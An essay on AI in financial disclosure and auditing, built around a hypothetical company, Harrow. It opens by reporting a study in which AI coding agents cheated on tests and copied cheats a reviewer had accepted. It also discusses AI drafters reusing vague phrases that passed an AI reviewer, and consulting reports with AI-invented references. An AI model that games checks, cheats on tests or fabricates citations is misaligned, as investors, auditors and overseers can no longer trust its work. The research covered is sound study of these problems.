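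Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. When an honest teammate warned the others before a cheat had been accepted, 20 percent cheated, compared with 82 percent when the same warning came after acceptance.

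Most of the results come from GPT-5.6 Luna, but they varied a lot by model. Being shown one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17 to 58 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when shown an accepted cheat. Harrow's choice of drafter could therefore matter more than its instructions.

A drafting tool may well have a similar shared record, which could include Harrow's old filings, competitors' filings, the SEC's published comment letters and a log of which paragraphs passed Harrow's own reviewer. If the log shows that "changes in customer demand" passed, the tool may reuse the phrase for a year when Harrow knows exactly which customer left.

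The 94 percent figure doesn't apply directly to filings. Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass, but Harrow can satisfy its reviewer by naming the lost customer, which should make gaming less common. However, the agents broke an explicit rule, and a vague but true sentence may not break any, so a drafter may have less reason to avoid writing one. Harrow's situation is closest to the agents' when its managers don't know why sales fell and the reviewer requires a reason, because the honest answer then fails the check, as correct code did.

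Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Harrow could mark an explanation as accepted only after someone has compared it with the sales ledger. Starting a new session for each filing would also help. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

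### What a summary restores and what it hides

If AI-written filings become hard to follow, investors can ask another AI to explain them. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarise a sample of MD&As and earnings calls from 2009 to 2020. The MD&A summaries were about 25 percent as long as the originals, and the call summaries about 30 percent. At that rate, Harrow's 10,000-word MD&A would be cut to about 2,500 words.

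Summaries of positive documents were more positive than the originals, and summaries of negative documents were more negative. A summary's tone also explained the share price reaction better than the original's did, especially for MD&As. Kim and colleagues measured tone with the 2011 word list. Companies with many machine readers have come to avoid the negative words on that list, but a summary in the model's own words may put some of them back, for example by turning "12 percent lower" into "declined".

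The study also measured "bloat" as the amount of text a summary removed. Companies had more bloat when they reported losses, and their share prices reflected information less efficiently. This is consistent with managers hiding bad news in extra words, but a company in trouble also has more to explain. All of these results are tentative because the paper carries a notice that its data, methods and conclusions are being re-evaluated.

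A summary can convey a document's overall tone correctly and still omit an important fact. Liu and Liu tested a common workflow in which a model takes notes on a long document piece by piece, then judges it from those notes. Bad news in the document had no effect on the judgment at any length, even 2,000 tokens, because the notes left it out. This doesn't contradict the share price results, which concern the tone of whole documents, not whether a summary keeps one particular paragraph.

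Harrow's sentence about its $3 million profit sends readers to two separate notes. A good summary would be clearer than the original, saying that Harrow lost $1 million before a one-off gain on a warehouse. A worse one would say only that Harrow made $3 million. Both are easy to read, so an investor who sees only the second has no sign that anything is missing.

The summaries in the study also scored slightly worse than the originals on standard readability measures, so shorter text isn't necessarily easier to read. Readers can check a summary if it links each figure to the relevant note, but without links they have to trust a second AI. If most investors read only summaries, Harrow has less reason to fix the original sentence, because fewer people will complain about it.

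### Whether filings should be shorter

The SEC thinks many filings are too long. Bloomberg Government reported in May 2026 that SEC chairman Paul Atkins was considering cutting back the required disclosures on executive pay and risk factors. The median annual report more than doubled in length between 1996 and 2013, according to research that Kim and colleagues cite. A 2024 report by Deloitte and the University of Southern California found that over 45 percent of the S&P 500 companies studied had lengthened their risk factor sections in the previous year.

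SEC officials base their case mainly on cost. The agency's chief economist, Joshua White, pointed out that companies have to verify and stand behind their disclosures as well as write them. Sebastian Gomez Abero, a deputy director, argued that investors' tools will have no data to process if companies decide not to go public. Levy replied that AI makes the length of filings increasingly irrelevant, and that the SEC should think more about how managers may bias what AI readers see. Andrew Behar, who runs the shareholder group As You Sow, accused the SEC of trying to suppress information just as investors have become able to handle more of it.

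Levy is right that AI makes it much easier to find something in a long filing. But Liu and Liu's results suggest that length still affects how much weight an AI gives to what it finds, and better models have reduced that effect but not clearly removed it. White's point about cost also still holds, because although AI can draft another page of risk factors in seconds, Harrow's executives still have to make sure the page is true.

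Which disclosure requirements the SEC cuts matters more than how many pages the cuts save. Harrow could drop its generic warning that losing a major customer "could harm our results", and people and software would have less to read. But if it could also leave out the fact that it had lost one, a summary of the filing couldn't include that fact.

Ani Huang of the Center On Executive Compensation has suggested another option, a short layer of essentials for people and a tagged layer of data for AI. People would have less to read, and software would still get the detail. But Harrow would then have two accounts of the same year, and someone would have to check that they agreed. For financial data, the SEC has instead put the XBRL tags in the report that people read.

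## How well auditors review work that software has already checked

Suppose Harrow estimates that it will lose 1 percent of what its customers owe. If an AI tool at its accounting firm estimates 3 percent, the auditor may dismiss the tool's estimate and accept Harrow's. If the tool finds nothing wrong with 1 percent, the auditor may accept that without checking further. In both cases, Harrow reports too much profit if 1 percent is too low. Experiments on practising auditors have found both mistakes.

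### Distrusting the firm's own AI

In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues found that auditors act less on a warning if it comes from AI. An earlier version of the study, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 170 senior associates at the four largest accounting firms, with an average of four years' experience. They played the auditor of a fictional bank and proposed how much the bank should add to its reserve for bad loans. Evidence from their own firm suggested that the bank's profit was $28 million too high. All participants saw the same evidence, but some read that it came from the firm's human specialists and others that it came from the firm's AI system.

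The bank had valued the property behind its loans in one of two ways. Either its loan officers had used their own judgment, or it had applied the same market data to every property. The average proposed adjustments, in millions of dollars, were:

| How the bank valued the property | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers' judgment | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Uniform market data | 19.8 | 11.2 |

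The source of the warning made no significant difference when the bank had relied on judgment. But when the bank had used market data, auditors asked for adjustments that were 43 percent smaller if the warning came from AI. They thought market data was better evidence whether or not the warning came from AI, but it clearly reduced their adjustments only when it did. Yet the bank had used only the two most favourable of three price indices, so its method was consistent but not neutral.

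Harrow could exploit this by picking market data that produces 1 percent. The estimate would look firmer than a credit manager's opinion, and an AI drafter could write a detailed description of the method in minutes.

The result is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers left out 29 people who got questions about the case wrong. The key finding was that the bank's method mattered more when the warning came from AI, but this was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16) when those people were included. Only 4 percent of participants had used AI on an audit, so auditors who now work with it every day may trust it more.

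Unfamiliarity may also explain some of the distrust. Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, asked highly experienced auditors to write about either their strongest or their weakest professional skill. Many ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest. The auditors then judged a company's discount rate, which is used to convert future income into today's value. Setting the rate too low can make an asset look too valuable. In every version of the case, a specialist warned that the company's rate was aggressive, but the specialist relied more heavily on AI in some versions than in others.

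Auditors who had just written about a weak skill gave the specialist's warning less weight when it relied heavily on AI, and accepted more of the company's figure, but those who had written about a strength did not. In a second experiment, auditors who had written about a strength gave the AI-reliant advice more weight than those who had written about a neutral topic, their commute (Moone, *Study*, 2026). Peecher and colleagues conclude that some distrust of AI is self-protection, and suggest that firms remind auditors of what they are good at. But the specialist's advice was always sound, so the experiments can't show whether more confident auditors would also accept bad advice from AI.

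### Accepting the software's answer

By contrast, Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, found that auditors were less sceptical of work done by automated tools than of the same work done by a colleague. Priming them to argue against what they read reduced the difference. Peters found no sign that relying on a tool made auditors less careful in their next task.

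These results don't necessarily conflict. Auditors may trust software when it saves them work, as a completed check does, and doubt it when it causes trouble. In the bank experiment, believing the AI meant telling a client to cut its reported profit, which is unpleasant and creates work.

Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment on 84 auditors that gives this idea some support. The auditors assessed a company's valuation of a business unit, which was too high because of planted errors. Some learned that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been too sceptical, and others that the partner thought they had not been sceptical enough. Each auditor also heard either that their analytics tool was more sophisticated than others on the market or that it was less sophisticated.

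When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors with the "sophisticated" tool gave more weight to evidence that supported the company. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the tool's reputation made no difference. The reputation seems to have made it easier for auditors to reach the convenient conclusion. But the sample was small for four groups and came from one researcher's professional contacts.

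Effort also affects checking outside auditing. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. Such experiments may exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found overreliance on automation and four that did not. The evidence of overreliance was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, perhaps because online workers gain little by checking carefully. However, Peters's participants were auditors, so expertise doesn't remove the problem.

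False alarms can also make auditors ignore a tool. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found that practising auditors were less sceptical about red flags from data analytics when the tool raised more false ones. In the earlier example of screening at the SEC, seven flags out of eight were wrong. At that rate, an auditor who has cleared seven legitimate entries may check the eighth less carefully.

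### Tests that somebody else built

Auditors also follow up less on the results of a data test they had no part in building. Li, Brazel and colleagues (2026), in *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, gave 173 audit practitioners a case in which a data test had found a possible sign of fraud in a company's sales. Some read that they had helped develop the test, and others that they had inherited it, with or without a memo explaining how a colleague had developed it.

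NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) gives the shares who said more work was needed and took the matter to their supervisor or the company:

| Participant's connection to the test | Followed up the red flag |
|---|---|
| Helped to develop it | 54% |
| Inherited it | 26% |
| Inherited it with a memo | 34% |

The researchers attribute the gap to a weaker feeling of ownership. The memo takes little effort, but its effect looks modest. If the groups were the same size, about five more people followed up in the memo group, a difference that, taken alone, could be due to chance.

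The test used ordinary data analytics, but almost every auditor works with AI tools that someone else built. Harrow's auditor won't have trained the model or written its instructions, and may not know which kinds of customer it handles badly. On these figures, about three-quarters of auditors in that position might not pursue a valid warning.

### Audit firms that invested in AI

The experiments show how auditors handle a single decision. Fedyk, Hodson and Khimich studied whether whole audits improved at the 36 largest US audit firms in *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?* (2022). They estimated each firm's investment in AI staff from more than 310,000 employee resumes, then compared it with later restatements by the firm's clients.

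A one-standard-deviation increase in recent AI investment was associated with a 5 percent lower likelihood of a restatement. If clients would otherwise have restated 100 of every 1,000 reports, that means 95 restatements instead of 100. Fees were 0.9 percent lower, and the number of accounting employees was 3.6 percent lower after three years and 7.1 percent lower after four.

AI may not have caused all of the drop in restatements, because audit firms choose whether to invest in it. A prosperous firm can hire more AI specialists and can also afford to turn away risky clients, which would reduce restatements even if AI had no effect. Restatements would also fall if auditors accepted AI's clean results too readily, because fewer errors would be found.

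*Client AI Adoption and Auditing* examined US public companies from 2010 to 2022. Companies that adopted AI for their products later had more restatements, but not more material misstatements. The paper interprets this as a sign that auditors were scrutinising them more closely and finding more errors. Researchers have therefore taken both fewer restatements, in one study, and more restatements, in this one, as evidence of better auditing.

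Some audit opinions offer a better test because later events can prove them wrong. An auditor must warn investors if there is serious doubt that a company can stay in business for the next year, and investors then see whether it does. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, a summary of research by Law and Shen, reports that audit offices that adopted AI became more accurate in these opinions and in those on companies' internal controls. This is stronger evidence that AI can improve an audit, though well-run offices may have been the first to adopt it.

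Law and Shen found more auditor jobs after AI adoption, especially at junior and middle levels, and no change in fees. Fedyk and colleagues found fewer accounting employees. Both findings could be right if firms adopted AI in growing offices while cutting staff elsewhere.

These studies mostly cover older AI, such as models that flag unusual transactions, and evidence on generative AI in audits is still thin. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes an experiment in which novices with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it, and experienced auditors with it did best. This is encouraging for audit planning, though listing a fraud risk is easier than pursuing it when the client objects.

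### Accountants using generative AI

More evidence comes from the people who keep the books. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used generative AI supported 55 percent more clients a week than those who did not. They also spent about three and a half fewer hours of a 40-hour week on data entry.

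*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) calculates that firms using AI closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner, about two weeks after the end of the month instead of three. Their ledgers also used 12 percent more categories. If Harrow divided "repairs" into pump repairs and building repairs, a reader could learn more from its accounts, provided the software put each bill in the right category.

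More detail doesn't prove greater accuracy, and these firms had chosen to use AI, so they may have been better organised to begin with. Choi and Xie therefore ran a pilot experiment and gave AI help to randomly chosen accountants, who categorised transactions faster and more accurately than the others. That supports the finding for simple bookkeeping, which is much easier to check than an explanation of why sales fell.

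More experienced accountants used AI more for categorising transactions but less for accruals, where spotting a bad suggestion takes judgment. The software gave each suggestion a confidence score, and senior accountants tended to step in when the score was low. Junior staff more often accepted low-scoring suggestions, according to Murray (2025) in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*. CFO Dive quotes Choi and Xie as saying that less experienced accountants may also underuse AI's suggestions.

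Confidence scores don't solve the problem even for experienced staff. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that when the software suggested different categories for an uncertain transaction, accountants still tended to follow it. The score may also mislead them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) points out that the probability a language model assigns to its words is not the probability that its accounting conclusion is right. A model could assign a high probability to "delayed orders" because many filings use the phrase.

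AI review may also change the work that reaches the auditor. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people produced more when they knew that an AI, rather than a person, would judge their work. The quality was lower for a given amount of work, and people used outside tools more, including language models. If Harrow's staff respond the same way, the auditor will receive longer explanations with less thought behind them.

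### What regulators found at the firms

Before AI arrived, the PCAOB had criticised auditors for relying too little on their firms' human specialists, according to the working paper on the bank experiment. Firms that replace those specialists with AI may keep the problem and, if the experiment's findings are right, make it worse.

For its *Thematic Review* (2025), the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined how the six largest UK audit firms test and approve automated tools, some of which use AI. All six tested whether a tool produced reliable results before releasing it, but none formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. Firms mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, often to manage software licences.

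One firm also reported how its use of certain tools compared with targets. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that such targets could lead auditors to neglect the results, because the firm can easily measure how often auditors run a tool but not how carefully they read what it produces. A team could meet its target by running the software on Harrow's ledger and filing the output unread.

The FRC found other gaps that affect how well people can review AI's work:

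- Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the form they used to approve it, though others put them in training and guidance.
- Some older tools had never gone through the formal approval process.
- Firms knew that AI created risks that their existing checks might miss, but were still planning the changes.

The first gap matters most given the inherited-test experiment. An auditor who doesn't know that a tool handles large one-off customers badly has no reason to doubt its result for Harrow.

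The firms answered in spring 2024, when they used generative AI mainly for chatbots and other office tasks, so they may have improved their procedures since. The FRC reviewed the firms' processes and a small sample of tools. It did not test whether auditors found errors that the tools had missed, so its review can't show how well auditors checked the tools' work. It does show that the largest firms weren't measuring how well their auditors did this.

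### Reports with invented references

A case outside auditing shows how little a general review may catch. In 2025, Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after a university researcher found that the report cited academic work that did not exist. Deloitte had used generative AI to help prepare the report, which was a consulting review of a welfare compliance system. The case is not direct evidence of how well Deloitte audits accounts, but accounting firms sell both consulting and auditing on the strength of their professional judgment.

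EY, another large accounting firm, withdrew a report after researchers found AI hallucinations in it, according to MY-CPE's *EY withdraws report after researchers spot AI hallucinations*. AB Magazine's *AI content review is crucial* suggests that somebody almost certainly reviews content like this before it goes out, but probably too loosely to notice what AI has invented.

Checking that a reference exists takes a minute and requires no accounting knowledge. Reviewers who read for argument and style can still easily miss an invented reference, because it looks just like a real one. An auditor who reads Harrow's explanation for its fall in sales has the same difficulty.

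### Learning without the routine work

Capisciolto's question about where junior accountants will learn to judge AI's results applies to auditors too. A junior who has spent weeks matching invoices can spot an odd one. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, cite research showing that auditors develop judgment on the job, starting with tasks that are easy to automate.

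Holmstrom and Peters expect that auditors who hand a task to generative AI will become less motivated and show worse judgment in later work. They have proposed two experiments to test this. In each, some auditors would assess a bank's loan losses themselves, while others would have AI do it. There are no results yet, and short experiments could not show what happens to a junior auditor after five years.

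Other evidence is indirect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people who received fluent help from a language model felt they understood a subject well but learned the least. This is a worry for a junior auditor who asks AI to explain Harrow's accruals. But Peters found that people were no less careful in the task that followed an automated one, though a single session is too short to test whether they lose skills.

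Choi and Xie's results don't prove that years of experience alone protect people from AI's mistakes, because their senior accountants learned the job before generative AI existed. Today's juniors may gain the same number of years without the same practice. But they may also have better tools and training, or spend the saved time on harder work, so they won't necessarily be worse.

Whether juniors still develop judgment could depend on how firms use the time that software saves. Early findings described in the University of Manchester's *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly and effectively* suggest that meeting clients, visiting sites and being mentored are vital for developing it. A junior who no longer matches invoices could visit Harrow's warehouse and ask why so many pumps are still there. If the firm gives that junior three more clients instead, the junior loses that training.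 In *Navigating Professional Skepticism in the Age of AI*, seven junior auditors in Sweden described AI as redirecting their scepticism more than replacing it, but seven people's impressions can't show whether they were catching more errors.

### Where people add most

Reviewers are most useful when they bring in evidence the software didn't have. Harrow's auditor can ask the sales staff why the largest customer stopped ordering, then compare their answer with letters from the customer.

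People can also question choices made before the calculation. Software may confirm that the invented bank applied its price indices correctly to every loan, but an auditor should ask why the bank used two indices and left out the third. AI could raise that question too, but somebody has to press the client for an answer and be willing to reject a poor one. The bank experiment suggests that auditors need help with this.

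Some ways of presenting AI's work make people better at checking it. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations reduce overreliance when checking an answer is easier than solving the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. A link from Harrow's 1 percent to each customer's payment record would therefore help more than a page of reasoning. Asking people to decide before they see AI's recommendation also reduces overreliance. But this takes time, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that required checks can become a formality or make people cling to a mistaken first view. Asking auditors to decide first therefore makes most sense for a few large estimates.

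An auditor's signature adds little when the auditor sees only the software's conclusion and has no time to check the evidence for it. If a tool reports that 50,000 invoices match Harrow's bank records, an auditor who rereads the summary is unlikely to find an invoice that doesn't match. The auditor would do more good by spending that time on Harrow's 1 percent bad-debt estimate, since calling three late-paying customers might show whether it is believable.

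## What the rules ask of auditors, and arrangements that keep their review independent

US law holds particular people responsible for Harrow's 1 percent bad-debt estimate, regardless of who or what calculated it and even if an AI reviewer approved it. But the rules allow wide variation in how much a person checks, so two auditors can both comply while one contributes far more to the review than the other.

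### What executives sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement or misleading omission, and that the financial information fairly presents the company's position. They must also tell the auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in the company's controls and about any fraud involving management.

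Unlike the auditor's opinion, the certificate covers the MD&A. If Harrow's chief executive knows that the biggest customer has left, signing a report that blames "delayed orders" is a legal risk, even if an AI drafter wrote the phrase and an AI reviewer passed it. Under section 906, an executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. An executive who only skimmed the paragraph is harder to punish, because the certificate is limited to what the signer knows.

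Section 404 covers internal controls, the procedures that make errors in the accounts unlikely. Management must assess them every year, and at larger companies the external auditor also gives its own opinion on them. A typical control at Harrow might require a second manager to approve the bad-debt estimate. If AI now produces the estimate, Harrow also needs controls over the data the model receives, who can edit its instructions, and what happens when the vendor replaces the model in October.

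### Hohl's statement

Ho reported that SEC staff had considered issuing reminders about AI instead of detailed rules. On 3 December 2026, Kurt Hohl, the agency's chief accountant, published a statement titled "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting ...", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

Hohl said that management remains responsible for accurate statements and effective controls and can't pass that responsibility to a technology vendor, according to 观点新媒体. Companies should use their existing control frameworks to govern AI tools and have people review more of the output while a system's reliability is unproven. Later they may check fewer outputs as they are produced, but management still answers for the system's design, deployment, output and monitoring. Hohl called overreliance on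 AI tools a failure of human accountability.

This sensibly lets Harrow stop reading every invoice match, but it is hard to decide when a system has proved reliable. A year of agreement among three AI reviewers isn't enough, because they may share an error. Harrow needs some evidence from outside the software. The statement's principles apply equally to a company that lacks such evidence and doesn't realise it.

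In line with September's executive order, the SEC now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. Researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people, but the SEC also uses it for ordinary business software. An SEC (2024) web page now has the heading "Super Intelligence at the SEC" and calls the agency's AI task force the SI Task Force. Bramwell (2026) reports that President Trump has said the SEC plans to make the term mandatory. If the requirement covered company filings, investors' software would have to search for both names to follow a company's use of AI from year to year.

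### What counts as evidence

The central text for auditors is the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence. Under this standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else. Asking the company's staff is never enough alone to settle an important point. Collecting more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence", and this limit also applies to adding a fourth AI reviewer to read the same draft as the first three.

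The PCAOB amended this standard and a related one, AS 2301, to deal with software that analyses electronic data. The PCAOB says the changes apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so Harrow's first audit under the new text is of its 2026 accounts. The SEC explained in its order approving the amendments that they specify, among other things, what auditors must do when they select items for further investigation during detailed testing.

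One new paragraph, .10A, covers electronic information that a company received from outsiders and then gave to its auditor. Suppose Harrow forwards a customer's purchase order. The auditor must find out where the order came from and how Harrow handled it, then either test whether Harrow changed it or test Harrow's controls over such files. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets auditors skip that testing if they conclude, after weighing the risks, that there is no more than a remote possibility that someone modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable.

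Image generators make that conclusion harder to defend. The PCAOB speech *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency* describes a rise in fake expense receipts made with AI, and quotes an executive at the expense-software company SAP Concur who tells customers, "Do not trust your eyes." AS 1105 doesn't require auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. They must do more work if something suggests a forgery, but a good forgery shows no signs of being fake. Getting the purchase order from the customer is safer.

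AS 1105 also offers three ways to choose what to test, and each supports a different conclusion:

| What the auditor tests | Example at Harrow | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Every item | Software matches all 50,000 invoices to bank records | Every invoice, but only for the errors that matching can reveal |
| Selected items | A person examines the 40 invoices the software flagged | Those 40 |
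| A sample | A person examines invoices drawn to represent the whole set | The whole set, with some uncertainty |

The standard explicitly allows automated testing of every item, so an auditor doesn't need to have people repeat it. But results from hand-picked items "cannot be projected to the entire population", so an auditor who has examined every flagged invoice can't use those results to estimate the error rate among the other 49,960.

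If the audit firm's AI tool estimates bad debts at 3 percent and Harrow reports 1 percent, AS 1105 requires the auditor to do enough further work to resolve the conflict. It doesn't require the auditor to side with the tool, which may be wrong. Bacudo reports that, under AICPA guidance, auditors should distinguish AI from standard automation when they assess risk. The distinction matters here because a fixed formula gives the same estimate each time it gets the same data, but a language model may not.

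AS 1105 has stricter rules for when a company hires a specialist, such as a property valuer. The auditor must examine the specialist's data, main assumptions and methods, and needs stronger evidence if the company could influence the result. The standard defines a specialist as a person or firm, so an AI model probably doesn't count as one, but examining the same three things would still be a good way to start checking an AI-made estimate. Harrow can influence a model far more easily than a valuer, since it can change the instructions and run the model again.

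### Regulators on judgment

The people who oversee auditors expect them to keep a large role. Jim Logothetis, the PCAOB's chair, thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job and will make accounting stronger (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). Botic, the acting chair in December 2025, was more worried. He welcomed AI's ability to analyse whole sets of transactions but warned that relying on it too much could erode auditors' scepticism and judgment (CFO Brew, 2025, *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB*).

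Richard Moriarty, who heads Britain's FRC, takes a view close to Logothetis's. In City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief*, he said accountancy loses low-level tasks with every change in technology and has to reinvent the parts of the job that add real value. He was personally optimistic that it could, provided firms and professional bodies make the effort.

The experiments on overreliance give Botic's worry some support. Rules can ask auditors for judgment, but nobody can see it in a finished audit file, where a ticked box looks the same whether the auditor spent a day on Harrow's estimate or ten seconds. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, has tried to be more specific about AI in general. It gave its examiners a framework that sorts uses of AI into risk tiers, covers people both in and on the loop, and includes independent challenge. The framework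 doesn't apply to pump makers or their auditors, but audit firms could rank their own tools in the same way, with invoice matching near the bottom and bad-debt estimates near the top.

### Four tests of a meaningful role

An outsider can judge whether an auditor's review of AI-checked work means anything by asking about four things that leave a trace.

The auditor should have evidence that the drafter did not supply. Harrow's AI drafter wrote the explanation for the fall in sales, and it can also produce a schedule of orders that supports the explanation. An auditor who compares the two has checked only that the drafter's output is consistent. A letter from the customer or a bank statement sent directly by the bank is independent of the drafter. The sales ledger falls in between, because it is Harrow's own record, but people and systems created it month by month before anyone needed to explain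 the year's results.

Reviewers need time and skill to use the evidence they are given. Suppose a senior associate has two hours to approve 40 areas that the software has cleared. Three minutes per area is enough to open a summary but not to trace a single payment. The reviewer also needs skills that fit the task, because someone who has never estimated bad debts won't know that the age of unpaid invoices matters more than their number.

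The third test is authority, and auditors formally have a lot of it. The SEC generally won't accept a 10-K whose accounts lack a clean audit opinion, so an auditor who refuses to give one can stop Harrow from filing properly. But the partner who can refuse also has to keep the client, and the associate who found the problem usually doesn't sign the opinion. The associate therefore needs a way to escalate the problem even if the partner would prefer not to hear about it.

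Finally, the firm should record how often its reviewers altered a figure, demanded more evidence or overruled the software, and whether they were right. If reviewers have cleared 300 AI results in a row, either the software is excellent or they aren't checking it properly. To find out which, the firm has to test them with cases where it already knows the answer. It should not set a target for changes, because auditors would meet it by disputing trivial points.

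### Asking banks and customers directly

A confirmation, a written reply sent directly to the auditor by a bank or customer, is the oldest way to get evidence that the drafter didn't supply. Harrow's customers owe it $40 million. If the 20 largest owe $30 million of that, replies from those 20 cover three-quarters of the total. The auditor can also ask a bank to confirm the loan balance and say whether Harrow has broken any loan conditions.

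Confirmations take staff time and goodwill, and many customers don't answer. A customer that confirms it owes $2 million hasn't promised to pay, so the reply is evidence that the debt exists but not that 1 percent is a reasonable allowance for losses. A routine request for balances also wouldn't reveal the lost customer, which may have paid everything it owed before it left.

AI creates a new weakness if the customer's accounts department uses it to answer such requests, since it may approve whatever figure the request contains. Leaving the amount blank helps, because the customer then has to look it up. If Harrow supplies the email address, it could also send the reply itself, so the auditor should find the address independently.

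### Reading filings that the software passed

Confirmations don't show how often the software misses things. To find out, someone has to review in full a random sample of the filings it has passed. The sample has to be random because a person who chooses which filings to open will choose suspicious ones, which can't represent the rest.

The number to read depends on how rare the misses are. If a share p of passed filings contains a miss, the chance that one randomly drawn filing is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one miss, that second figure must be no more than 0.05, so:

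n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

If 5 percent of passed filings hold a miss, roughly the rate at which four AI models all overlooked a loan condition in Gun's study, this gives 58.4, so a person must read 59. At 1 percent, the answer is 299. The formula treats each draw as independent, which is close enough when the sample is a small part of a large pool. It also assumes that the person spots every miss, which is a much bigger assumption. If the person spots only half, the reading doubles:

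| Passed filings that hold a miss | Filings to read if the person spots every miss | Filings to read if the person spots half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

If a deep check costs $4,000, as in the earlier example, checking 59 filings costs $236,000 and checking 299 costs about $1.2 million. A regulator could afford either, and the random checks would also act as a deterrent if companies knew about them.

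Finding one miss in 59 filings is compatible with the software having a true miss rate anywhere from almost zero to about 9 percent. Finding none suggests only that the rate is below about 5 percent, again assuming the person would have noticed a miss. A regulator needs to read several hundred filings to estimate the rate reliably or to tell whether it has risen since last year.

Reading the filing is also not enough. If Harrow has left out its lost customer, a person who has only the text is no better able to detect the omission than the software. SEC staff can write to Harrow and ask what the delayed orders were, which makes their full reviews more valuable than an investor's close reading. Harrow's auditor is examining only one company but can use the same arithmetic inside the audit, for example by randomly selecting and checking 59 of the customer accounts that its software has cleared.

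Regulators may be moving towards targeted inspections of auditors. Logothetis wants PCAOB inspectors to use each firm's own assessments to find risky clients and accounting areas, and said this could allow more inspections, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Targeting should turn up more problems per inspection. But if a firm's AI tool has wrongly rated Harrow as safe, an inspector who starts from the firm's ratings is less likely to open Harrow's file. Keeping some random inspections would show how often targeting misses files like this.

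### Planting errors

The sampling formula depends on how often a person spots a miss. An audit firm can measure that by planting errors. It takes a copy of a cleared file, changes a payment date or removes a contract, and passes it to a reviewer as normal work.

Suppose a firm plants 20 errors and its reviewers find 12, or 60 percent. If 5 percent of cleared files contain a real error that was missed, reviewers will catch one in only 3 percent of the files they read. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, they would have to read 99 files, instead of the 59 they would need if they caught every error. Because 20 planted errors is a small test, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 36 percent, and reviewers would then need to read 165 files.

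The direct cost of testing reviewers with planted errors is modest, mostly the time spent creating and finding the errors. Firms have to work on copies and keep a list of the planted errors, because one that reached the real accounts would do serious damage. Reviewers may also resent the test, or start looking for anything that seems planted.

A more serious weakness is that firms will plant only the errors they can think of. A wrong date is easy to insert and has a definite answer, but a vague explanation such as "changes in customer demand" is much harder to plant. A firm could give the reviewer a file in which the ledger shows the loss of a large customer and the draft doesn't mention it. If an AI model generates the planted errors, people or a different model should write some of them, or they may leave out the kinds of error that the software under test misses.

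### Different evidence and changing checks

Firms can also make their AI reviewers more independent of one another by giving them different information. One could read the draft filing, while another estimates bad debts from the payment records alone. If that estimate is 3 percent and Harrow's is 1 percent, the auditor has a disagreement to investigate. A model that saw Harrow's figure first might have found reasons to support it.

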